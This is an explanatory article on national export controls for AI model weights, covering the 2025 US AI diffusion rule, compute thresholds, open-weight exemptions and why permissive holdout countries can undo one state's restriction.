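# National export controls on AI model weights and the problem of holdout jurisdictions

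## What are model weights, and how does a state control their export?

An export control on model weights is a law that requires a government licence to send the weights of an advanced AI model abroad. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run and modify the model without its developer's help. States have long licensed the export of goods and information that have both civil and military uses. In January 2025 the United States added the weights of the most advanced AI models to its list of controlled items, but it never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Such controls face an unusual difficulty because weights are a computer file that companies in more than one country can produce, and once any of those companies posts the file on the internet, people everywhere can download it.

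### The file

A model consists of a program, which fixes the sequence of calculations, and weights, which are the numbers used in those calculations. Training starts with nearly random weights and adjusts them, using a vast quantity of data, until the model's outputs improve. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the 2025 US rule covered the weights but not necessarily the model's architecture (the layout of the calculations) or its ancillary code. That choice makes sense because the weights are the part that takes an expensive training run to produce.

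In July 2026, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the model at 2.8 trillion parameters (here, another word for weights) and 1.56 terabytes. A file of that size fits on an ordinary external hard drive and takes about three and a half hours to send abroad over a connection of one gigabit per second. Running the model is harder than copying it. Notebookcheck gave the Nvidia DGX B200 as an example of the necessary hardware. This data-centre server has 1,440 gigabytes of graphics memory, slightly less than the size of the file. Few people could run K3 at home, but a company that rents servers could.

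K3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone may download its weights. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and gives customers access only through a paid interface (Leung, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*).

Nobody can undo an open release once copies exist. On 27 July, the day of Willison's post, seven providers already offered K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. If Moonshot had then deleted the file from Hugging Face, where it had posted it, those providers and everyone else who had downloaded the file would still have had their copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the same fact, that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Moonshot's licence does little to change this. It requires a separate agreement from any business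 that sells hosted models and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot could sue a large company that ignored this term, but it has no means of finding the copies on private machines.

### Sending, publishing and selling access

A developer can send its weights to a named recipient abroad, such as a partner company in Seoul. It can publish them, as Moonshot did. Or it can keep them on servers it controls and sell access, so that customers send requests and receive replies. The law may treat these acts quite differently.

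When a company wants to send model weights to a named recipient, officials can investigate the recipient, then refuse the transfer or allow it on condition that the recipient guards the file. They cannot do this when a developer publishes the weights, because even the developer does not know who will download them. Restricting publication also raises a constitutional problem in the United States, because requiring a licence to publish looks much more like censorship than requiring one to send a file to a customer. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections regardless.

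Selling access to a hosted model does not transfer its weights, and whether it counts as an export is unsettled. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, had long advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider ships no "commodity, software, or technology to the user". The same reasoning might apply to a hosted model.

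In June 2026 the government acted on the opposite view. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order. Khawam explains that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, but called the finding narrow and disputed that it justified a recall. According to Steptoe,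 Fable 5 later returned after Commerce's own AI laboratory had tested a new safety filter.

The order's legal basis remains in doubt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats as unsettled whether a provider exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. An article in Just Security argues that export law fits poorly because its drafters had in mind separate transfers of fixed information between known parties, while a hosted model produces new output on demand for users who may be anonymous. The order still worked within about a day, because Anthropic's customers had never received the weights. A similar letter to Moonshot in August, even from a government with full authority over the company, would have left every existing copy of K3 in place.

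### The list, the licence and the penalty

An export control begins with a list of items. The US list is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with civil and military uses. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 4E091 covered closed frontier weights until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

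A company that wants to export an item first establishes whether it falls under the EAR. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it now is, and some foreign products that contain US components or were made with US technology. Whether a covered item needs a licence depends on the list entry, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. If it does, the company applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a stated policy, often a presumption of approval or denial for exports to a given group of countries. BIS can also require a licence for particular items or recipients without issuing a general rule, by sending a single company what lawyers call an is-informed letter.

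Export rules vary by destination. Before November 2026, for example, US rules required a licence to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also required one for shipments anywhere to a company if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in a Group D:5 country. That group consists of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Without the headquarters test, a Chinese company could take delivery through a subsidiary in a country that needed no licence. In November BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need licences, because it saw a higher risk that buyers there would pass the chips on.

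A state can enforce penalties only against parties it can reach. It can fine or prosecute a company at home. The United States can put a foreign company on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that nobody may supply with items subject to the EAR without a licence. BIS has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion of the chip rules. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions and a downgrade of the country's export control status among the measures the agency may consider. The measures against foreign companies and governments depend on the target wanting something from the United States, whether chips, software or a market.

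If a developer in California sends a file of controlled weights to a laboratory in Toronto, that is an export. If the laboratory then forwards the file to a company in Paris, that is a re-export, and the US rules still apply because a US-origin item stays under the EAR wherever it goes.

A deemed export takes place within the United States, when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there. The EAR treat this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the Californian developer gives a Brazilian engineer on a temporary visa access to the file in its San Francisco office, it has exported the weights to Brazil. Such rules are a heavy burden for AI companies because their research staff come from many countries.

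Storing unclassified technology on a foreign server does not count as an export if the company encrypts the data end to end to an approved standard, gives no outside party the means to decrypt it, and does not deliberately store it in a Group D:5 country. But if the company knowingly gives someone a password or key that opens a controlled file, it needs the same authorisation as for sending them the file itself.

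Most of the law about open weights depends on whether they count as "published". Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, technology or software is published when its owner has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by posting a file on a public website. Published information is generally not subject to the EAR, so anyone can send it anywhere without an export licence. Under official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), sellers of software already needed no licence to supply foreign customers if they made it publicly available at no more than the cost of production and distribution. Mondaq's summary notes that how far the exemption covers a particular open-weight model may depend on the model's own licence. Terms like Moonshot's, which restrict some commercial users, make it debatable whether the exemption applies.

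The rule's drafters chose to include this exemption, and they have made exceptions to it. Some published encryption software stays under the EAR, as do computer files for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, if they are posted online in a form ready for an automated machine tool. US regulators have already controlled the publication of files they considered dangerous enough, although controls on posting don't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

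### Training compute

A list entry for weights needs a test that separates advanced models from ordinary ones. Governments have turned to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in for capability, because officials have no agreed scale for what a model can do and developers learn much of it only after training. A developer can estimate training compute before it starts, and an inspector can check the figure against the chips and time used. CEPA traces the idea in US policy to President Biden's executive order of late 2023, which told the Commerce Department to make companies report models above a certain level of computing power. The 2025 weights rule set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and, according to Mondaq, counted later training such as fine-tuning towards the total.

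A common approximation gives a sense of that number. It multiplies six by the number of parameters in use for each token (a fragment of text, often a short word) and by the number of tokens in the training data. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter when the model computes an output and four more when the training procedure works backwards to correct the weights. The relevant parameter count for Kimi K3 is smaller than its headline figure. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company's own description of the model, gives 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion, because the model routes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Suppose that a model of this shape trains on 30 trillion tokens, a figure chosen purely for illustration:

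6 × (1.04 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

This is less than a fifth of the 2025 threshold. The same model would have to be trained on about 160 trillion tokens to reach it. Leung's report gave K3 about 50 billion active parameters, which would halve the total. A regulator can demand the true numbers from a domestic developer, but may have to rely on such estimates for a foreign one.

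Compute is also an imperfect measure of capability. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers now improve models through more efficient algorithms, better design and techniques applied when the model runs, none of which need add much to the training compute. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that has produced highly competitive open-weight models, though it accepts that export controls do appear to limit Chinese companies' computing resources. Compute still matters, but a fixed threshold becomes less useful as methods improve, because each year developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, and models that would once have exceeded the threshold fall below it.

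### Restricting states and holdouts

A restricting state is one that limits the export or publication of weights. A holdout jurisdiction is a state that permits the release of weights which another state restricts, and that has developers able to produce them. The second condition matters because permissive law in a country with no AI industry may make no difference to what the world can download. A state may be a holdout for some capabilities and not others, since its developers may be able to match last year's best models but not this year's. A state can also restrict one act and permit another. For example, the 2025 US rule required a licence to send closed frontier weights abroad but did not restrict open publication.

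A licence requirement can stop a law-abiding company from sending a particular file to a particular customer. It is much less clear whether one state's law can keep weights of a given capability from becoming public anywhere, because the law may not apply to every developer who could release them. Another article in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow Chinese progress, and would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models. If that is right, a restriction by the United States alone would lead people to download other developers' weights with much the same capability. A restriction has a real effect for as long as no developer abroad can match the restricted models.

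## Why can one permissive country undo another's restriction?

A restriction has an effect from when the restricting state's own developers would have published the weights until somebody abroad publishes weights that can do the same things. If the foreign weights come out first, the restriction causes no delay.

### The earliest date

Take one capability, such as breaking into a company's network without human help. For each country i, let T(i) be the date on which a developer there would first publish weights with that capability if no government interfered. If nobody there ever would, T(i) is "never". The argument needs four premises:

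1. People everywhere can download weights from any country, and nobody can recall the copies.
2. A ban in one country stops publication by developers in that country only.
3. Weights with the same capability are equally useful wherever they come from.
4. Developers in other countries keep to the dates they had already planned.

It follows that the world gets the capability at the earliest T(i). A ban in country r removes T(r) from the list and leaves the other dates alone, so

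delay from a ban in r = max(0, T(next) − T(r)),

where T(next) is the earliest date among all the other countries.

Suppose that developers in country A would publish on 1 March 2027, those in B on 1 September 2027 and those in C on 1 June 2028.

| Countries that ban publication | The world gets the weights on | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 March 2027 | none |
| A | 1 September 2027 | 6 months |
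| B | 1 March 2027 | none |
| A and B | 1 June 2028 | 15 months |
| A, B and C | never, unless someone leaks or steals them | indefinite |

A ban in B achieves nothing by itself, but it adds nine months once A has acted. So the value of each country's ban depends on which others have joined, and a government that considers only the effect of its own ban will underestimate what a joint ban could do. CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, drew a similar conclusion about export controls in general. It argued that where broad agreement is slow, the United States should work with the countries that can make the item before it resorts to acting alone.

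If A's developers always meant to keep the model closed and sell access to it, T(A) is "never", and the world gets the weights from B in September whether or not A has a ban. Leading developers often keep models closed in this way. According to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), Meta made its Llama weights widely available through 2025 but offered Muse Spark in 2026 only through its own applications and a paid interface. OpenAI has likewise kept its flagship models proprietary while publishing the smaller gpt-oss models. A ban on publishing Muse Spark's weights would have delayed their release only if Meta had changed its mind and decided to publish them.

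Real governments don't know these dates, so Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats the time until someone obtains a substitute as random. Each route to a substitute, such as independent development, theft or a foreign release, has a constant chance of succeeding per unit of time. If the routes are independent, their rates add up, and the average wait is one divided by the total. The same arithmetic works for countries. If three countries each publish at a rate of 0.5 a year, the average wait is 1 ÷ 1.5 years, or eight months. If one of them bans publication, the average wait rises to twelve months, and if two do, it rises to twenty-four.

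This makes the result in the table less extreme, because a ban in any country that *might* have published first now delays the expected date at least a little. The second ban still adds three times as much delay as the first. But Commey's formula assumes that the routes share no common shocks, such as a newly published training method that helps every laboratory at once.

### Delay as a weakest-link good

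A public good benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to supply it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount supplied is not always the sum of individual contributions. Under a weakest-link rule the community gets the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain, and under a best-shot rule it gets the largest. Delay in publishing weights follows the weakest-link rule because everyone can get the weights once they are published in any one country.

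Cuts in carbon emissions work differently, since one country's cut helps somewhat even if its neighbours do nothing. *Why cooperate?*, Barrett's book on global public goods, has separate chapters on "weakest links", "aggregate efforts" and "mutual restraint", the last being about what states ought not to do. A limit on publishing weights is mutual restraint, but it is also a weakest-link problem because its effect depends on the most permissive country.

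Hirshleifer found that communities undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly confirmed the prediction that free riding would be least under the weakest-link rule. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to the original article, gives the reasoning most clearly. With two parties, neither gains by contributing more than the other, because the excess is wasted. Each therefore matches the other up to the most it is willing to give, so both contribute the lower of the two limits. If A would accept a two-year delay and B one year, both delay for a year.

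That helps only if both countries want some delay. If B's government sees only harm in delay, its limit is zero, and A has no reason to hold its developers back beyond B's date. A longer delay would then require changing B's mind, for example through payment or pressure.

For people who want the weights to be public, publication is a best-shot good, because one developer's release serves everyone. Hirshleifer's theory therefore predicts that many governments that would like free weights will wait for someone else to pay for the training run. Developers may release weights in far fewer countries than allow it, unless they have their own reasons to give weights away.

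### The unilateralist's curse

A well-meaning country can undo the others' restriction through honest disagreement about the risks and benefits. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) illustrate this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* with an example in which each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits exceed the costs and releases them, which lowers the temperature for everybody.

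In their model, N agents each estimate the value of an action whose true value is V, and each acts if its own estimate is positive. Every estimate is V plus an independent random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, one agent wrongly acts on a harmful project with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and the probability that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

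If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%, and with twenty it is about 97%. This happens even when no agent is biased or selfish, because the most optimistic agent decides for all of them, and that agent is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group.

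This effect of numbers also applies to model weights, where the agents are developers as well as states. Suppose that A and B each have five developers who judge independently, with the same values as before. The chance that at least one of the ten publishes is about 82%. A ban in A removes five of them and lowers the chance to about 58%. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, notes that national and international laws often counter the curse by giving the decision to an authorised body. A national government can be that body for its own developers, but no such body exists for developers across all countries.

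Other assumptions in the model fit this case poorly. It treats agents' errors as independent, but governments and laboratories read many of the same evaluations, so their errors may be correlated. If they are, a group of ten developers is less likely to include an extreme optimist than the formula implies. The model also assumes that agents care only about the common good and that the value of the action is the same whoever takes it. But a company that publishes weights may win customers and set a technical standard, while the harm from misuse falls mostly on other people. It may therefore publish even if it agrees with everyone else about the risks, and in that respect the model understates the problem.

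States, like individuals, can allow for the unilateralist's curse when deciding whether to act. Bostrom and his co-authors calculate that, under one set of assumptions about what agents know beforehand, those who allow for the curse should act only when their estimate exceeds a higher threshold, which rises from 0.54 with two agents to 1 with four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, also objects to treating the curse as a flaw inherent in agents. A permissive government ought to take another country's ban as some evidence that release is dangerous, but it will discount that evidence heavily if it suspects that the ban protects the other country's commercial lead.

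The permissive government is not always wrong, either. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another reply, argues that acting alone has usually turned out well, and that the curse's proponents concede that history does not support their case for conformity. The earliest-date model shows how long a delay would last, but not whether it would be desirable.

### Are the models interchangeable?

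US export law has long had a test for foreign substitutes. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the law as amended in 1988 let the government maintain a unilateral national-security control only on items with no foreign availability. Under criteria still listed in *Title 15* of the Code of Federal Regulations, an item has foreign availability if buyers can actually get it from a non-US source, in comparable quality and in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. Quantity hardly matters for a file that anyone can copy, so for weights the test would depend on quality. The president may keep a control despite foreign availability, but must then negotiate with the source countries to end that availability. A later provision of the US Code (2019) states that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective" in keeping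 those items from the people who want them.

Whether a model is of comparable quality depends on the task. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On a simulated company network, K3 completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. On 41 recent flaws in V8, a browser component, K3 never got as far as making the target run arbitrary code, while the most capable closed models did so on about twenty. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of those models.

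Given these results, a ban on publishing weights that can sometimes break into a weakly defended network would have come too late, but a ban on weights that reliably exploit browsers might still have caused some delay. T(i) therefore has to refer to a capability and not to "the best model".

Trust and licence terms matter too, though mostly to legitimate users. A hospital might refuse a foreign model because it doubts the developer, and a large hosting company might be unable to accept Moonshot's terms. A criminal has little reason to care about the licence. Some of the people a ban targets may therefore find it easiest to switch to a foreign model, while the ban burdens law-abiding users more.

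Hardware limits both groups. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for running K3. An attacker with a small budget may have to wait until somebody publishes a model that runs on cheaper machines.

### Would the other countries keep to their dates?

The premise that foreign plans stay fixed is the weakest of the four. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes how developers may release a product openly to respond to competitors or to enter markets where buyers are sensitive to price. A ban in A removes A's developers from the market for downloadable weights and leaves their potential users needing another supplier. If B's developers respond by moving their release from September to May 2027, A's ban delays publication by two months instead of six. If they already have a finished model and respond by releasing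 it in February, the ban makes the weights public a month earlier than they would have been without it.

Governments can add to the demand. The US order of June 2026 concerned access to hosted models, but it showed allied countries that they could lose such access within days. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one hedge for countries in that position. If more governments take that advice, developers in permissive countries will have more to gain from publishing their weights.

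A's restriction could also make B's developers less likely to release their weights. They may have planned to give them away only because A's developers were about to do so, and without that competition they may prefer to charge for access. It is unclear which effect is larger, and the US rule of January 2025 can't settle the question because it didn't restrict open weights.

Foreign release dates may also depend more directly on A's release, and A's ban achieves more by itself when developers elsewhere rely on A's weights. Suppose B's developers planned to take A's weights in March 2027 and adapt them by September. Without those weights, they must train a model from scratch, which takes until August 2028. C's developers, who need nothing from A, now publish first, in June 2028, so A's ban alone produces the fifteen-month delay that previously required bans in both A and B.

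A ban on publishing model weights does not prevent copying by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer only needs to be a customer of the stronger model's hosted service. To slow distillation, country A would have to restrict who can use its closed models or how much output users can collect.

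## What did the US rule of January 2025 control, and why did it exempt open weights?

The US rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and exempted published weights. BIS considered foreign substitutes when setting this scope. According to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), smaller models were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would have been ineffective. BIS expected foreign developers to keep producing stronger models, so it targeted only frontier models.

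Lawyers usually call the January 2025 rule the AI diffusion rule. The Biden administration issued it in its last days in office, according to Kharon, which sells compliance research. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave exporters until 15 May to comply so they could study the rule and comment on it.

Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, which a foreign government could use to train its own frontier model. A new list entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the other way to get such a model, which is to obtain the finished weights. BIS feared that a single leak would defeat the control, because a terrorist group that obtained the file once might keep the model's full capabilities permanently. Anyone with the weights could also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a hosted model from helping with weapons.

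### What counted towards the threshold

The entry covered the weights of any model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. The count included the main training run and everything after it, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and selecting the data. If a developer used 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on the main run and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> on later training, the total was 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> and the entry applied. BIS's worked example uses the approximation given earlier, six operations per parameter per item of training data.

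Developers often train a model partly on text that another model has written, and the rule's count of training operations allowed for this. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights were closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it.

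Suppose that a company trains a small model with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and that 30% of them use unpublished text from a closed model. The closed model took 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and 10<sup>24</sup> to write the text. The total is

(4 × 10<sup>25</sup>) + (8 × 10<sup>25</sup>) + (1 × 10<sup>24</sup>) = 1.21 × 10<sup>26</sup>,

so the entry covers the small model, though its own training used less than half of the threshold. If the generating model had been an open-weight one, the total would have been only 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If the company had used the generated text for 8% of its training, it would have had nothing to add.

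This part of the entry would have covered some distillation. But to enforce it, an inspector would have had to know where a company's training data came from, which is harder to check than how many chips the company used.

### Who needed a licence

Exporters needed a licence to send covered weights to any other country, including Canada and the United Kingdom. BIS created one exception, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, for companies headquartered in the United States or any of 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

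A company from the list could receive weights without a licence anywhere outside Macau and Country Group D:5, the group that includes China and Russia, as long as it stored them in a facility with specified security measures. A German company, for example, could have kept the weights in a secure data centre in Brazil. The location of a company's parent mattered more than its own, so a Brazilian company's subsidiary in Berlin would have needed a licence. An American developer would not have needed one to put its weights on its own servers in Singapore and serve customers there. The rule placed no new restriction on using hosted models through applications and paid interfaces.

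Companies from outside the list faced a presumption of denial, meaning BIS would refuse a licence unless the applicant gave it a strong reason not to. BIS explained the scope of this presumption inconsistently, applying it to every application for weights in one passage but promising a presumption of approval for the listed destinations in another. The regulation itself applied the presumption of denial only to end users that were headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the list.

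BIS waived the licence for deemed exports of weights to permanent regular employees of any company headquartered in a listed place, whatever the employee's nationality. The Brazilian engineer in San Francisco, from the earlier example, could have worked on the weights without a licence as a permanent employee. A visiting researcher on a short stay might still have needed one.

BIS also told American cloud companies to ask foreign-owned customers whether they meant to export the covered models trained for them, and warned that companies that did not ask might be helping to break the law. A cloud company in Virginia could train a covered model for the US subsidiary of an Indian group without exporting the weights, but the subsidiary could then easily send them to its parent. Under another provision, BIS claimed jurisdiction over covered weights that foreign developers had trained abroad on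 controlled chips.

### The three exclusions

The entry did not control:

1. **Published weights.** These were weights that met the EAR's definition of "published".
2. **Closed models below the open frontier.** These were models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model, using the most efficient published methods. The test of a match was "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".
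3. **Published models with limited further training.** A model derived from a published one stayed free unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25% of the training operations "defined in Note 2", whichever was higher.

Note 2 contains the second exclusion, so the 25% seems to refer to R, the number of operations needed to match the best published model. The explanation that BIS printed before the regulation gives 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> as the fixed amount in the third exclusion, but the entry itself gives 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and exporters would have had to follow the entry.

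A closed model trained from scratch with C operations therefore needed a licence only if

C ≥ 10<sup>26</sup> and C ≥ R.

If a developer had adapted a closed model from a published one, the additional training also had to exceed the larger of 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and R/4.

BIS specified that R could rise but not fall as methods improved, so that a model that had once fallen outside the control would not come back under it. Exporters could not rely on their own estimate of R alone. They could classify a model themselves using guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if any had been issued, or they could ask BIS for a ruling.

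### Four invented models

Suppose a company in a holdout jurisdiction trains a model called Ash with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and publishes its weights, making Ash the most advanced published model. The most efficient published methods could match Ash with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so R is 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer may then add up to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to a published model without needing a licence for the result.

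| Model | Weights | Training operations | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Published | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | No | First exclusion |
| Birch | Closed | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | No | Above the threshold but below R |
| Cedar | Closed | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes | Above both the threshold and R |
| Dogwood | Closed, adapted from Ash | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, plus 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> of further training | No | Further training within the limit |

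Before Ash appeared, when every published model had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Birch's developer needed a licence to send its weights abroad. The release of Ash removed that requirement, although Birch had not changed and neither BIS nor Birch's developer had any control over the release. Every other closed model trained with fewer than 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have become exempt too. If another company later published a model with an R of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, Cedar would also have become exempt.

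The publication of a single large model in any country, including China or France, would have lifted the US control on all closed models below it, after some delay while officials worked out the new value of R. This resembles an automatic version of the foreign-availability test in older US export law. BIS justified it in much the same way, reasoning that people who wanted a model for hostile purposes would not bother to steal a closed one if they could download a better one.

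However, the exclusion did not quite do this, because BIS described it in terms of how powerful a model was but defined it by the number of operations used in training. Suppose a fifth model, Elm, is closed, took 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and beats Ash on every benchmark because its developer has better private methods. BIS believed that closed developers had such methods. Elm would have escaped the control because it used fewer than 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, even though nobody could download a model as good.

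The rule could also have erred in the opposite direction, by continuing to control some closed models after efficient open models had made the control pointless. The earlier illustrative figure for a model shaped like Kimi K3 was about 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the best published model in the world had needed only that many, R would have been well under 10<sup>26</sup> and the second exclusion would have exempted no additional models. An American developer would still have needed a licence to export an old, inefficient closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, even if the published one was better.

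### BIS's reasons for exempting open weights

Two of BIS's reasons depended on the state of the technology in January 2025. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a control at that level would not have covered any open-weight model then available. BIS described models at that threshold as "the next generation". It also judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computing power and partly because closed developers kept their best methods secret.

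BIS also argued that publishing weights did more good than harm. Open weights let small research groups study model safety and build defences against cyberattacks, and let governments and independent researchers examine the models for dangers. They also let small companies work in fields where the leading developers lacked expertise. BIS gave the example of translation, where small companies had built many of the best applications on open models. By contrast, BIS thought that only the developer, parties who negotiated with it, and thieves could use closed weights, so restricting their movement would do little harm to other people.

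BIS described its decision to exempt open weights as consistent with its general practice, and cited a July 2024 report on open-weight models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. NTIA had recommended monitoring the risks of open weights instead of immediately restricting the weights. BIS repeated the commitment to monitor the risks and consider what to do if they grew. It did not list free speech among its reasons.

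The argument from benefits is the strongest of these reasons, because it does not depend on open models staying behind closed ones. The argument that open models were weaker would have failed as soon as somebody published one as good as the best closed models. However, BIS said only that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now", and it gave no figures for either. Both would have grown as open models became more powerful, and BIS did not explain how it would recognise when the risks had come to outweigh the benefits.

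The rule itself would only have loosened in response to that event. A strong and large open release would have automatically raised R and freed closed models, but BIS would have had to write a new rule to control open ones. This makes sense if the drafters thought that a control on publication by Americans would fail once foreigners could publish equally good models, but less sense if open releases are the greater danger, because the controls would then have weakened just as the danger increased.

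### Objections to the rule

The exemption had an odd result for exports to countries that were not listed. BIS would probably have refused a Seattle developer a licence to send its weights to a company in Warsaw, however well that company guarded its servers, but the developer could lawfully have posted the same weights on the internet for that company and everyone else to download. In the rule's defence, developers that have spent heavily on a closed model rarely want to give it away, and BIS observed that they kept their best weights closely held. The control therefore relied on commercial secrecy to prevent the most damaging kind of release.

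The rule also did little to prevent theft of weights stored in the United States. Its security conditions applied to weights stored abroad, so a developer that kept its weights in California had no new duty to protect them. BIS was concerned that each copy sent to another country gave thieves another place to attack. That is a reasonable argument for limiting foreign copies, but such limits don't help if the original is easier to steal.

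Chatham House's objection that developers can improve models with little extra training compute applies to this rule too. BIS accepted that better measures of capability might appear and said it would consider them. But it defended compute as a reasonable proxy because a model of a given design generally performs better with more training. A capability test would have been closer to what BIS cared about, but developers would have found it harder to plan around.

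The complaint that mattered politically was about the burden on American companies. After the change of president, BIS called its own rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to "stymie American innovation", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The charge of complexity is fair, because to classify one model, a company might have had to trace who wrote its training data and find out how many operations it would take to reproduce somebody else's model. The claim about innovation is weaker for weights, because American developers could still publish their models, sell access to them worldwide and store them abroad in secure facilities. The heavier burden probably fell on chip sales, which the rule limited by country.

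BIS also said that the rule had harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to Kharon. The list of favoured places looks hard to defend to those left off it. It included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, so a company in Munich could receive weights that a company in Vienna or Warsaw could not, although all three cities are in the same single market. Poland and Portugal were left off despite being military allies of the United States. BIS had chosen places whose governments took steps to prevent diversion and whose companies it expected to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. A government outside the list could get a larger allowance of chips by giving the United States assurances, but the rule offered no similar way to get the exception for weights.

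A common limit on weights would need the cooperation of the countries offended by the list. But few of them had developers near the threshold, so their cooperation mattered less than China's, and China would have faced a presumption of denial under almost any version of the rule. Jenner & Block add that the concerns that led to the rule remained after BIS disowned it.

### How the rule ended

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, and promised "a much simpler rule" in its place. The announcement came two or three days before exporters had to comply. The summary of a later decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, dates the press release to 13 May (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)), but a footnote in the decision gives 12 May.

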